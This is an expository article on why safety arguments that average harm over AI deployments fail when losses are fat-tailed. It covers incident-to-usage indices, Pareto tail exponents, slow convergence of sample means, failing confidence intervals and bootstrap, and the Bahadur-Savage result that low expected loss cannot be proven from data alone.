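# Fat-tailed losses and safety arguments based on average harm from AI deployments

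## Safety arguments that average harm over deployments

A mean-based safety argument is the argument that an AI system is acceptably safe because its average harm per deployment is low. An analyst counts the recorded harms, divides by the amount of use, and takes a low or falling result as evidence that the system does more good than damage. A deployment is one unit of use, such as a query, a task or a customer installation. A loss is the harm from one deployment or incident, measured in lives or money, and is never negative.

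Arguments from average harm work well when harms are frequent and similar in size, as with small billing errors. They are less clearly sound when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls so slowly with its size that rare, enormous losses can account for most of the expected harm. Years of incident records may then include none of the losses that contribute most to the average.

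### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how insurers might cover AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions with little human oversight. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) grew by roughly 100% a year, reaching 3.77 times its 2023 level. Its index of usage grew by roughly 350% a year, reaching 19.26 times its 2023 level. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by about 80% over the two years.

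The incident index is an unweighted average of four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced and public; OpenAI's disclosures, such as content moderation actions; Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts; and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index combines user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. Trout and colleagues recomputed the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the public incident reports and the lawsuits, so its incident index relied only on company disclosures, which have patchy data for 2023.

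The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the lead author's employer. Fortune (2025) described the company as a start-up building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The company nonetheless acknowledges the weakness of its index. Three annual data points are too few to formally establish a trend. The incident series mix realised harms with allegations in court and misuse that a company stopped in time, and most of the usage series describe consumers, although the analysis is mainly about businesses.

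Underreporting is harder to assess. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many cases never reach a database. If the public record captured the same share of incidents every year, underreporting would not affect a ratio indexed to its own starting value. But Trout and colleagues suspect that the share has fallen, as AI becomes routine and single failures attract less coverage. The true decline in the ratio would then be smaller than the measured one. Company disclosures have the opposite bias, since a firm that invests more in detection finds more violations.

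Calculating a rate of harm requires dividing the number of incidents by a measure of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for self-driving cars, using the autonomous miles on file at California's motor vehicle department. General-purpose models have no unit of exposure as clear as the mile. Providers meter usage in tokens, which are fragments of text, but a token in a joke carries less risk than one in a command that deletes a company's database.

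Even if better data removed all these defects and confirmed the 80% fall, Trout and colleagues point out that the ratio would still not show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses. Expected harm per unit of use is the number of incidents per unit of use multiplied by the average loss per incident. If the number of incidents per unit of use falls by 80% while the average loss rises fivefold, expected harm stays the same. Trout and colleagues also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses air travel to illustrate the limits of counting. An ordinary crash kills between 100 and 400 people, and safety management sensibly tries to reduce the number of crashes. He then imagines a crash that kills everyone who has ever flown, which a tally of crashes would count as just one more event.

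### The general argument

Trout and colleagues call their result directional, and much of their report concerns catastrophic losses. They do not conclude from their ratio that frontier AI is safe, but others might draw that conclusion from such figures.

Let L be the loss from a single deployment and B its benefit, which for simplicity is a known, fixed amount. The expected loss, or true mean, is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses: multiply each loss that could occur by its probability, and add up the products. Statisticians call this an expectation and write it E[L]. It includes losses that nobody has seen yet. The sample mean, by contrast, is the average of the losses actually observed. After n deployments with losses L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, it is

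M = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n.

The mean-based safety argument then runs:

1. M is small.
2. Therefore E[L] is small.
3. Therefore B − E[L] is greater than zero, and the deployment is worth having.

The inference from line 1 to line 2, from the sample mean M to the expected loss E[L], is the step open to question. Even with a perfect record, M depends only on losses that have happened, while E[L] also depends on losses that could happen. Line 1 may be false because the record is incomplete, but better reporting would fix that. Line 3 follows by arithmetic if E[L] is small enough relative to B.

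Versions of this reasoning appear across the literature on AI safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several types of argument, including threshold-based and comparative ones. A threshold-based argument uses formal analysis or statistical modelling to show that the estimated residual risk is acceptable. A comparative argument might show that a system's misclassification rate is no higher than a human's at 95% confidence. An average over trials is the most natural evidence for both, though neither has to rest on a sample mean. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test close to line 3, under which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost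 of controls and the remaining risk. This test is coherent as a statement about true expectations, but those expectations are difficult to estimate.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of binary outcomes, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request. The paper proposes estimating expected harm by multiplying the failure rate by how common the request is in real use and by the severity of the harm. In its example, the language model Command R failed to refuse 59% of test requests about self-harm and 70% of those for sexual content. After weighting by real-world prevalence, the estimated frequencies were 0.03% and 4.2%. Self-harm would therefore count for very little in the estimate unless it were given a high severity weight. If a category's worst case has never occurred, that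 weight cannot be derived from records of past harm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general criticism that a system's excellent averages can hide a handful of extreme errors. The paper contrasts this with aircraft certification, where the target is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. No test programme could measure a probability that low directly, so engineers argue from the design that the aircraft meets the target.

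### A worked example with two outcomes

Simple arithmetic shows that probabilities of that order are enough to make the argument fail. Suppose each deployment of a system brings a benefit of 1 and carries a 2-in-a-billion chance of a loss of one billion, with no loss otherwise. The expected loss per deployment is 0.000000002 × 1,000,000,000 = 2. The expected net value is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, even though almost every deployment yields a net benefit of 1.

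If the system runs 100 million times and the deployments are independent, the chance that no loss occurs is (1 − 0.000000002)^100,000,000, which is very close to e^(−0.2), or 82%. When no loss occurs, the sample mean of the losses is zero and the observed net value is +1 per deployment. An analyst who applied the three-line argument would then approve the system. An analyst who also asked for a margin of error would approve it too, because the usual formula estimates uncertainty from the spread of the observed losses, which is zero when every observed loss is zero.

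In the remaining 18% of cases, the record makes the deployments look far worse than they are. A single catastrophe puts the average loss at ten and the average net value at −9, when the correct net value is −1. No record of this length can show −1, because the possible values are +1, −9, −19 and so on, and only their probability-weighted average is −1. More data help, but slowly. The chance of a clean record is still 37% after 500 million deployments and falls to 5% only after about 1.5 billion.

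The loss in this example cannot exceed one billion, so its distribution is not fat-tailed and the standard theorems of statistics apply. But 100 million deployments are too few for those theorems to be useful. A fat tail makes the problem worse because catastrophes then have no single known size, and an analyst who has seen one disaster still has little idea how large the next might be.

### Variance, limit theorems and the tail exponent

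Variance and standard deviation measure how widely a loss varies around its true mean. The variance is the expected squared distance between the loss and that mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In the two-outcome example, the mean is 2, the variance is about 2 billion, and the standard deviation is about 44,700.

The law of large numbers justifies averaging. If the draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution with a finite mean, the sample mean approaches the true mean as the number of draws grows. Taleb stresses that this holds even when the variance is infinite. But the theorem describes only the limit, and does not specify how many draws are needed to get close to it.

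The central limit theorem, which requires a finite variance, describes how quickly the sample mean converges. For large n, the error of the sample mean is approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to that of a single draw divided by the square root of n. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the typical error. For the two-outcome system, where the standard deviation of a single deployment is 44,700, the typical error after 100 million deployments is 44,700 / 10,000, or about 4.5. That is more than four times the size of the true net value of −1. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 takes 8 billion deployments.

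The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose name is also attached to the observation that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land. Losses start at some minimum m, and the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(L > x) = (m / x)^α.

α (alpha) is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a fatter tail. In Taleb's table of wealth, 1 person in 250 has more than 2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than 4 million and 1 in 4,000 more than 8 million. Each time the threshold doubles, the share of people above it falls to a quarter, so α is 2. Real losses need not follow the Pareto formula at every size. A distribution counts as fat-tailed here if, for large x, the chance of a loss above x is roughly proportional to x to the power of −α.

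Sorting losses into bands, each with limits twice as high as the band below, shows how α determines whether the expected loss is finite. Each step up doubles the size of the losses and multiplies their probability by 2^(−α), so a band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the expected loss as the band below it. The contributions shrink and their sum is finite when α is above 1, but when α is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. Variance depends on squared losses, which quadruple at each step, so it is finite only when α is above 2.

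| Tail exponent of the loss | True mean | Variance | Sample mean as independent data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Finite | Finite | Approaches the true mean; the central limit theorem eventually gives the size of the error |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | Infinite | Approaches the true mean, but the central limit theorem in its usual form does not apply |
| 1 or below | Infinite | Infinite | Grows without limit |

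For a Pareto loss with minimum m and α above 1, the true mean is αm / (α − 1). If m is 1, the mean is 1.5 when α is 3, 3 when α is 1.5, and 11 when α is 1.1, so when α is near 1, a small error in α causes a large error in the expected loss. Most individual losses are also well below the mean. For the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, with α a little above 1.1, Taleb puts 92% of observations below the mean.

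A loss distribution has infinite variance when the expected squared deviation from the mean is infinite, although the mean may be finite. Writers often call this "undefined variance". It can't be observed in a data set, because any finite list of losses has a finite variance. Conventions for the exponent also differ, and some authors use the power in the density (the curve whose area gives probabilities), which is α + 1 instead of α.

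An infinite expectation differs from an undefined one. Because a loss is never negative, its expectation always exists, as either a finite number or plus infinity. An expectation is undefined only when its positive and negative parts both diverge, which leaves infinity minus infinity. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with α = 1 in both tails. A deployment with a bounded benefit and an infinite expected loss has an expected net value of minus infinity. Its expected net value could be undefined only if the benefit also had an infinite mean.

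## How sample means behave when variance is infinite

For tail exponents between 1 and 2, the sample mean M still approaches the expected loss E[L] as records accumulate, so a safety argument based on the mean could succeed with enough data. The ordinary central limit theorem can't be used to work out how much is enough, because it requires a finite variance. A more general theorem gives the amount needed, which is often unattainable. It also implies that M is usually below E[L], so most datasets make a system look safer than it is.

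As a running example, suppose losses are independent draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a minimum of 1, where the unit could be a thousand dollars of damage. The true mean is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6.

### The generalised central limit theorem

A record of n such losses contains, on average, n · x^(−α) losses larger than x. That number equals 1 when x = n^(1/α), so n^(1/α) is the typical size of the largest loss on record. For a million losses with α = 1.2, that size is 100,000.

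The smaller losses vary as well. The variance of the losses below a cut-off K is roughly proportional to K^(2−α), and the variance of their total is roughly proportional to n · K^(2−α). Setting K to n^(1/α), the order of the largest loss, makes n equal to K^α, so the variance of the total is of order K² and its standard deviation is of order K. The total of the smaller losses therefore typically differs from its expected value by an amount of the same order as the largest loss. When α is above 2, the typical error of the total is of order √n, which in a large sample is far bigger than the largest loss, so no single observation matters much.

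The generalised central limit theorem makes this rough argument exact. Taleb attributes it to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. Let Sₙ be the total of n independent losses with the same power-law tail, with α above 1 and below 2. As n grows, the distribution of

(Sₙ − n · E[L]) / (b · n^(1/α))

approaches a stable distribution with exponent α, where b is a constant that depends on the tail. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies of a variable reproduces the same shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is stable with exponent 2, and adding n copies stretches it by √n. A stable distribution with exponent α stretches by n^(1/α).

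The lecture notes *Alpha-Stable Probability Laws and Generalized Central Limit Theorem* derive the result for the simpler case of symmetric distributions. Every distribution has a characteristic function, a transform that identifies it uniquely. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their individual ones, so for n variables with the same distribution it is the nth power. If a variable has mean zero and finite variance, its characteristic function near zero is about 1 − A · k², where k is the argument and A is half the variance. The nth power is then approximately e^(−nAk²), the characteristic function of a normal distribution. If the tail exponent α is below 2, the characteristic function near zero is instead about 1 − A · |k|^α, where A is a different constant. The nth power is then approximately e^(−nA|k|^α), the characteristic function of a stable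 distribution with exponent α.

Losses are not symmetric, so their limiting distribution needs a second parameter, the skewness β. It equals the weight of the right tail minus the weight of the left tail, divided by their sum. Losses have no left tail, so β is 1. The limiting distribution then has a power-law right tail, with the same α as the individual losses, and a left tail that falls faster than a normal curve's. The fat right tail remains after averaging, so even the mean of a million such losses has infinite variance.

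In the borderline case, α = 2, a Pareto loss still has infinite variance, but the centered sum converges to a normal distribution when divided by √(n log n) instead of √n.

### How slowly the error shrinks

The sample mean is the total divided by n, so its typical error is proportional to

n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

With a finite variance, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. In general, a tenfold cut takes 10^(α/(α−1)) times as much data when the variance is infinite and α is between 1 and 2. At α = 1.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), and the multiplier is 1,000. At α = 1.2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/6), and the multiplier is a million. A developer with one year of incident records would then need a million years of records at the same volume to make the average ten times as precise.

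In the running example, the limiting distribution implies that the mean of a million losses differs from the true mean by an average of about 0.77, or 13% of the true mean. That may be accurate enough for some purposes, but reducing the error to 1.3% would take a trillion losses.

### Why most records understate the mean

The skewness of the limiting curve also determines the direction of the error. For a stable variable centred on its mean, with α above 1, the probability of a value above the mean is

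ρ = 1/2 + (1 / (πα)) · arctan(β · tan(πα/2)).

*The argmin process of random walks, Brownian motion and Lévy processes* (2016) credits this positivity formula to the mathematician Zolotarev. With β = 1 and α between 1 and 2, the angle πα/2 lies between 90 and 180 degrees, where the tangent is negative. The arctangent function returns the equivalent angle between −90 and 90 degrees, which is πα/2 − π. Substituting it gives

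ρ = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/α = 1 − 1/α.

The probability that the sample mean falls below the true mean therefore tends to 1/α as n grows. This limit is 67% at α = 1.5 and 83% at α = 1.2. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* gives the same value of ρ for stable processes with no negative jumps, which correspond to one-sided losses.

For a single loss the imbalance is larger still. The share of a Pareto distribution lying below its own mean is

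1 − ((α − 1) / α)^α.

This is 81% at α = 1.5 and 88% at α = 1.2. The table compares these values with those for large samples.

| Tail exponent of a Pareto loss | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | Single losses below the true mean | Large-sample means below the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (finite variance) | 100 times | 70% | 50% |
| 1.75 | 215 times | 77% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 81% | 67% |
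| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 87% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 1 million times | 88% | 83% |
| 1.1 | 100 billion times | 93% | 91% |

As the sample grows, the imbalance shrinks from its value for a single loss, but it disappears only if the variance is finite.

The sample mean is nonetheless unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals E[L] at every sample size. Rare samples that contain a huge loss overshoot E[L] by enough to offset the many that fall short. The probability of falling short times the average shortfall therefore equals the probability of overshooting times the average overshoot. In large samples, this makes the average overshoot 1 / (α − 1) times the average shortfall, or twice the shortfall at α = 1.5 and five times at α = 1.2.

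In the running example, about five in six records of a million losses have a sample mean below the true mean of 6, by 0.46 on average. The rest have a sample mean above it, by 2.3 on average. About one record in 250 contains a single loss of at least 10 million, which alone adds 10 or more to the sample mean.

The sample mean is an unbiased estimate of average harm, but at α = 1.2 the mean of a single record will probably understate that harm. A regulator deciding whether to approve one system usually has only one record, so asking for an unbiased estimate does not help. An unbiased estimator suits someone who will make many estimates and can tolerate the errors in each.

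A run of declines in the running average is similarly weak evidence that the underlying risk has fallen. The average declines whenever a new loss is smaller than the average so far, which happens nearly nine times in ten in the example. It therefore tends to drift down, with occasional jumps up.

### The share of the mean beyond the largest recorded loss

The shortfall arises because part of the expected loss comes from events larger than any on record. For a Pareto loss, the share of the true mean contributed by losses above a level K is (K / m)^(1−α). Replacing K with the typical largest of n observations, m · n^(1/α), gives a share of

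n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

The exponent is the same as in the error rate. With a million observations, the share is 1% at α = 1.5, 10% at α = 1.2 and about 28% at α = 1.1.

Taleb contrasts this hidden share of the mean with the hidden probability, which is the chance that the next loss exceeds every loss on record. After n losses, that chance is about 1 in n, however fat the tail. An analyst can use ordinary counting methods to estimate how often losses pass a level within the range of the data. Those methods are unreliable for estimating the mean, which weights each loss by its probability, because losses larger than any on record can make up a large part of the mean even though they are unlikely.

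Taleb gives the example of an engineer who designs a levee from the record of past floods and assumes that no flood will exceed the worst one on record. But the worst flood on record also exceeded every flood before it, so the same method would have ruled it out. An estimate of AI incident severity has the same flaw if it takes the worst incident to date as the worst case.

### Standard errors and the bootstrap

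Analysts can't rely on the usual margin of error to reveal the problem. It is based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the observed losses divided by √n. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean. Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021) note in *The HulC* that such intervals fail when α is below 2.

In the running example, a record of a million losses has a 37% chance of containing nothing above 100,000. Losses up to that level supply 90% of the true mean, so the average in such a record is about 5.4. Their standard deviation is about 122, which makes the standard error about 0.12. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 5.2 to 5.6 and excludes the true mean of 6. A 95% interval should miss the true mean in only 5% of records, but here it usually misses when no loss exceeds 100,000, which happens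 in more than a third of records.

More data do not solve this problem, because the shortfall and the standard error shrink at the same rate, in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)). Whatever the size of the record, there is a 37% chance that no loss exceeds n^(1/α), and in those records the average is about 4.9 standard errors below the true mean. Without a very large loss, both the average and the standard error are lower, so the records that underestimate the mean most also appear the most precise.

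The bootstrap is a common alternative when an analyst doubts that the sample mean is approximately normally distributed. A computer draws n losses at random, with replacement, from the n recorded ones and computes their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the averages estimates the sampling error. The method assumes that resampling the recorded losses approximates drawing new losses from the true distribution.

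Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that when the variance is infinite and the sample mean has a stable limit, the bootstrap distribution of the suitably scaled mean approaches a random distribution as n grows, rather than that limit. Two analysts with equally large samples from the same source would therefore obtain different bootstrap distributions. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved the same result differently.

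When the variance is infinite, the spread of the bootstrap averages depends heavily on the size of the largest recorded loss. In a large sample, about 37% of resamples omit any given loss, another 37% include it once, and the rest include it two or more times. This hardly affects the average if the variance is finite, but with an infinite variance the largest loss is as big as the typical error in the total. Resamples also can't contain a loss greater than the largest one recorded.

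Kuchibhotla and colleagues point to subsampling as one method that still works when variance is infinite. It computes averages from much smaller subsets of the data, then rescales their spread to the full sample size. The rescaling requires the rate of convergence, which depends on the tail exponent α, so the analyst must first know or estimate α.

The HulC method splits the data into batches, averages each batch, and reports the range from the lowest average to the highest. The range misses the true mean only if every batch average falls on the same side of it. When each side is equally likely, the chance of this with six batches is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With one-sided losses and α = 1.2, each batch average falls below the true mean with a probability of about 5/6, and all six do so with a probability of (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. Restoring 95% coverage requires 17 batches. An adaptive version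 uses subsampling to estimate the asymmetry, so the user does not have to know it in advance.

Analysts can also check the data for signs of infinite variance. Taleb recommends tracking the largest squared observation as a share of the sum of squares. This share tends to zero as data accumulate if the variance is finite, but new extremes keep pushing it back up if the variance is infinite. The check is informal, and a record with no large losses so far can pass it even if the variance is infinite.

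### Kappa, a measure for finite samples

Limit theorems describe very large samples and leave open what happens with 30 or 100 observations. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure called kappa (κ) for samples of a stated size. Let D(n) be the expected absolute difference between the total of n observations and its expected value. This quantity is finite whenever the mean is finite, so it remains usable when the variance is not. Kappa is the number that satisfies

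D(n) / D(1) = n^(1 / (2 − κ)).

For normally distributed data, D(n) grows as √n and κ is 0. If κ were 1, D(n) would grow in proportion to n, and averaging would not reduce the error. For a stable distribution, κ equals 2 − α at every sample size, and for Pareto losses with α below 2, κ approaches that value as n grows.

The table gives Taleb's published values for Pareto losses. The last column converts the kappa for 100 observations into the error of their average, as a percentage of the error of a single observation. For normal data, this percentage would be 10%.

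| Tail exponent | κ for 30 observations | κ for 100 observations | κ in the limit | Error remaining after averaging 100 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 1.75 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.449 | 0 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0 | 13% |

At these sample sizes, the error shrinks more slowly than the limiting rate suggests. At α = 1.5, an error shrinking as n^(−1/3) would fall to 22% of its starting value after 100 observations, but the published kappa implies 29%. For this reason Taleb objects to treating Pareto losses as if they already followed a stable distribution, a practice he associates with the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. His calculations show kappa still some way from its limit even after 1,000 observations. The 1/α result is also a limit, so the probability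 in a short record may differ from it.

The normal approximation can also be poor when the variance is finite. Taleb regards any kappa above 0.15 as a sign that the approximation is highly unreliable. Pareto losses with α = 4 have a finite variance, but their kappa is still 0.211 after 100 observations. He puts kappa at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 and between 0.3 and 0.7 for single stocks. He argues that in finance, a finite mean is a more natural dividing line than a finite variance.

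Some of the sample sizes in the 2018 paper are unreliable. To match the precision of 30 normal observations, the paper gives 120 observations for a Student's t distribution (symmetric and bell-shaped) with α = 3, and 543 for a Pareto distribution with the same exponent. Both numbers come from a shortcut formula that does not follow from the definition of kappa. Applying the definition directly gives about 44 and 60, respectively.

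Taleb's later book gives sounder figures, calculated for stable distributions on a common scale. To estimate the mean as reliably as 30 normal observations would, an analyst needs 79 observations from a one-sided stable distribution with α = 1.75, 737 with α = 1.5, 1.88 million with α = 1.25 and 186 trillion with α = 1.125. If the analyst doesn't know whether α is 1.25 or 1.5, the required sample size is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 2,500.

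Taleb prefers to estimate α from the whole sample and calculate the mean from the formula αm / (α − 1), rather than averaging the losses. In the running example, a million losses determine α to within about 0.001, and the resulting estimate of the mean is off by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.77 for the sample mean. This improvement requires the Pareto formula to hold above 100,000, where the record typically contains about one loss. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.2 beyond that point, the true mean would be infinite, but the record would look almost the same.

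## What data can prove about the sign of expected harm

A theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) implies that no test can establish that expected loss is low, however many deployments the record covers, unless the analyst assumes something about losses too rare to appear in the record. A test can, however, establish that expected loss is high. Likewise, without such an assumption, data can establish that a deployment's expected net value (its benefit minus its loss) is negative, but not that it is positive.

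### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Suppose a regulator approves a system only if a test shows that its expected loss is below a limit c. The test is a rule that turns a record of n losses into a decision to approve or not. Its error rate is the highest probability of approving a system whose expected loss is c or more. Its power is the probability of approving a given system whose expected loss is below c. A useful test has a low error rate, such as 5%, and a power close to 100%.

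The theorem applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one of them, and every mixture of two members is also a member. Over such a class, no test of the mean has power above its error rate. A test with a 5% error rate would approve safe systems at most 5% of the time, so the regulator could do equally well by approving one application in 20 at random.

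The proof works by contamination, which means mixing a tiny chance of an enormous loss into a safe distribution. Let P be the loss distribution of a safe system, with a mean μ below c. Under a second distribution, P′, the loss comes from P with probability 1 − ε and equals a single huge value y with probability ε. The mean of P′ is

(1 − ε) · μ + ε · y,

which equals c when y = μ + (c − μ) / ε. A system with distribution P′ is therefore unsafe, and the test may approve it at most 5% of the time. But with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n deployments produces the huge loss, and the record then has the same distribution as a record from P. The probability of approval under P′ is thus at least (1 − ε)ⁿ times the probability of approval under P. It follows that

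power at P ≤ 5% / (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 100 million, the huge loss is absent from a million observations 99% of the time, so the power is at most 5.05%. A smaller ε with a larger y brings this limit as close to 5% as desired. The choice of y can also shift the mean by any amount. With ε at 1 in 100 million, a possible loss of $100 billion adds $1,000 to the expected loss per deployment, and one of $10 trillion adds $100,000.

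A record with no losses is compatible with any expected loss. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a construction that shows this. Each deployment causes either no loss, with probability a^(1/n), or a loss of u, so the probability of no losses in n deployments is a. The expected loss per deployment is m if u = m / (1 − a^(1/n)). For example, if the probability of a loss is about 1 in 1.44 million, a million deployments have a 50% chance of causing no losses. That chance is the same whether u is $1.44 billion, which makes the expected loss per deployment $1,000, or $1.44 trillion, which makes it $1 million.

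The theorem does not depend on fat tails. If losses have a maximum under P, they also have one under P′, and all their moments are finite. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, notes that the impossibility remains even if all moments exist. Assuming that losses have some maximum does not remove it either, because the analyst must know a value that losses cannot exceed.

Collecting data until the evidence seems sufficient does not help either. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the theorem covers sampling plans in which the researcher decides after each observation whether to continue, provided that sampling is certain to stop eventually.

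These results are compatible with the law of large numbers, because no fixed number of deployments is enough to bring the sample mean close to the true mean for every distribution. In the earlier two-outcome example, the chance of a clean record fell to 5% after about 1.5 billion deployments. If the catastrophe is a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely, the expected loss is still 2, but the chance of a clean record takes about 1.5 trillion deployments to fall to 5%. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) points out that the impossibility disappears if only one distribution is under consideration. An analyst who does not know which distribution applies cannot tell whether the record is long enough.

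### Why high expected loss is easier to prove

Adding a small chance of an extreme loss to a distribution of non-negative losses can raise the mean by any amount, but a small contamination can lower the mean only slightly because no loss is below zero. For example, mixing in a one-in-100-million chance of zero loss lowers the mean by at most one part in 100 million. Data can therefore support a lower limit on expected loss even if nothing is known about the tail.

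Markov's inequality is the simplest way to obtain a lower confidence bound on the expected loss. A non-negative loss has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its mean. After observing a single loss x, an analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that the expected loss is at least x/20.

In 2005, the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a way to calculate a lower limit on expected loss from n independent losses, which reduces to Markov's inequality when n is 1. Cutting a stick of length 1 at n random points gives n + 1 pieces, whose lengths serve as weights for an average of the n recorded losses and one added zero. The cuts are repeated many times, and the 5th percentile of the resulting averages is the 95% lower limit. Gaffke conjectured that this limit is valid at every sample size, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026, according to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean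 of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026).

If 100 deployments each cause a loss of exactly $1,000, Gaffke's method gives a lower limit of $970 on the expected loss. The same record gives no upper limit, because it is also compatible with a small chance of an arbitrarily large loss. A valid 95% upper limit for non-negative losses must be infinite in at least 95% of records. A formula that always returns a finite upper limit has no guaranteed coverage, because for some distributions the probability that its limit exceeds the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero.

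*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) presents further tests for showing that the mean of a non-negative quantity exceeds a given value, including one that generalises a standard test for proportions. In simulations with six distributions, including a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, the new tests detected a mean above the given value more often than most earlier methods with a guaranteed error rate. Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that average spending stays within a budget as a possible application. Without a known ceiling on spending, though, the tests can only show that the average exceeds the budget, so failing to find an excess is not evidence that spending is within it.

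A valid lower limit can also be far below the true mean. If the record contains no losses, the limit is zero, even if the expected loss is enormous. Data can therefore prove that expected loss is high only if enough of the harm comes from losses frequent enough to be on record. Zhu and Duchi calculated how much data this takes when the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2. With n observations, the smallest excess that a valid test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/α)), the same rate as the error of the sample mean. No test can improve on this rate without assumptions about the tail.

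### The sign of expected net value

For net value, the asymmetry depends on whether benefits have a known ceiling. Suppose no deployment can bring a benefit greater than b. Then b minus the net value is never negative, so the results for losses apply to it. Data can put a lower limit on its mean, which gives an upper limit on expected net value. An analyst may therefore be able to prove that expected net value is negative, but can never prove from the record alone that it is positive.

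Suppose, for example, that each deployment has a benefit of at most 1, and that 10 of 1,000 deployments cause a loss of at least 300, a threshold the analyst fixed in advance. The exact binomial method gives a 95% lower limit of about 5.4 in 1,000 on the probability of such a loss. Expected loss is then at least 0.0054 × 300, or about 1.6, and expected net value is at most −0.6. This holds for any tail shape, because unseen losses could only lower the net value. Even a billion deployments without a loss would not support a comparable argument that expected net value is positive.

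If benefits have no known ceiling either, as when both benefits and losses are fat-tailed, the record can't prove that a technology does more good than harm on average, or the reverse. If each deployment had a one-in-100-million chance of a benefit worth 100 billion, that would add 1,000 to its expected net value, but a million deployments would usually pass without the benefit occurring. If losses have a known ceiling and benefits do not, data can prove that expected net value is positive but not that it is negative.

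### Upper limits on probabilities

The theorem doesn't apply to probabilities, because they can't exceed 1. Mixing in an event with probability ε changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε. A record can therefore support an upper limit on how often a specified harm occurs, even when it can't support one on expected loss.

The rule of three gives this limit for a harm that has never occurred. If the harm has probability p in each of n independent deployments, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

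p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. After n deployments without an event, the analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This is the one-sided case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions that dates from 1934. The usual two-sided interval allows 2.5% of error on each side, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

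The rule allows p to be as high as 3/n, and at that value the next n deployments have a 95% chance of containing at least one event. So even after a billion clean deployments, a catastrophe could still be very likely within the next billion.

### Assumptions that allow an upper limit

Setting an upper limit on expected loss requires information about the tail from outside the record. The table shows how different assumptions affect the conclusion about the two-outcome system after 100 million clean deployments. The true expected loss is 2 and the benefit is 1, so the true expected net value is −1.

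| What the analyst assumes | Conclusion about expected loss |
|---|---|
| Losses are never negative | No upper limit |
| No loss exceeds one billion | At most 30, with 95% confidence |
| The standard deviation is at most 44,700 | At most 19.5, with 95% confidence |
| Large losses follow a power law | None, because there are no losses to fit |
| The loss is zero or one billion, with every probability equally plausible beforehand | 10 |
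| The loss is zero or one billion, with a 50% prior chance that its probability is below 10^(−30) | 0.1 |

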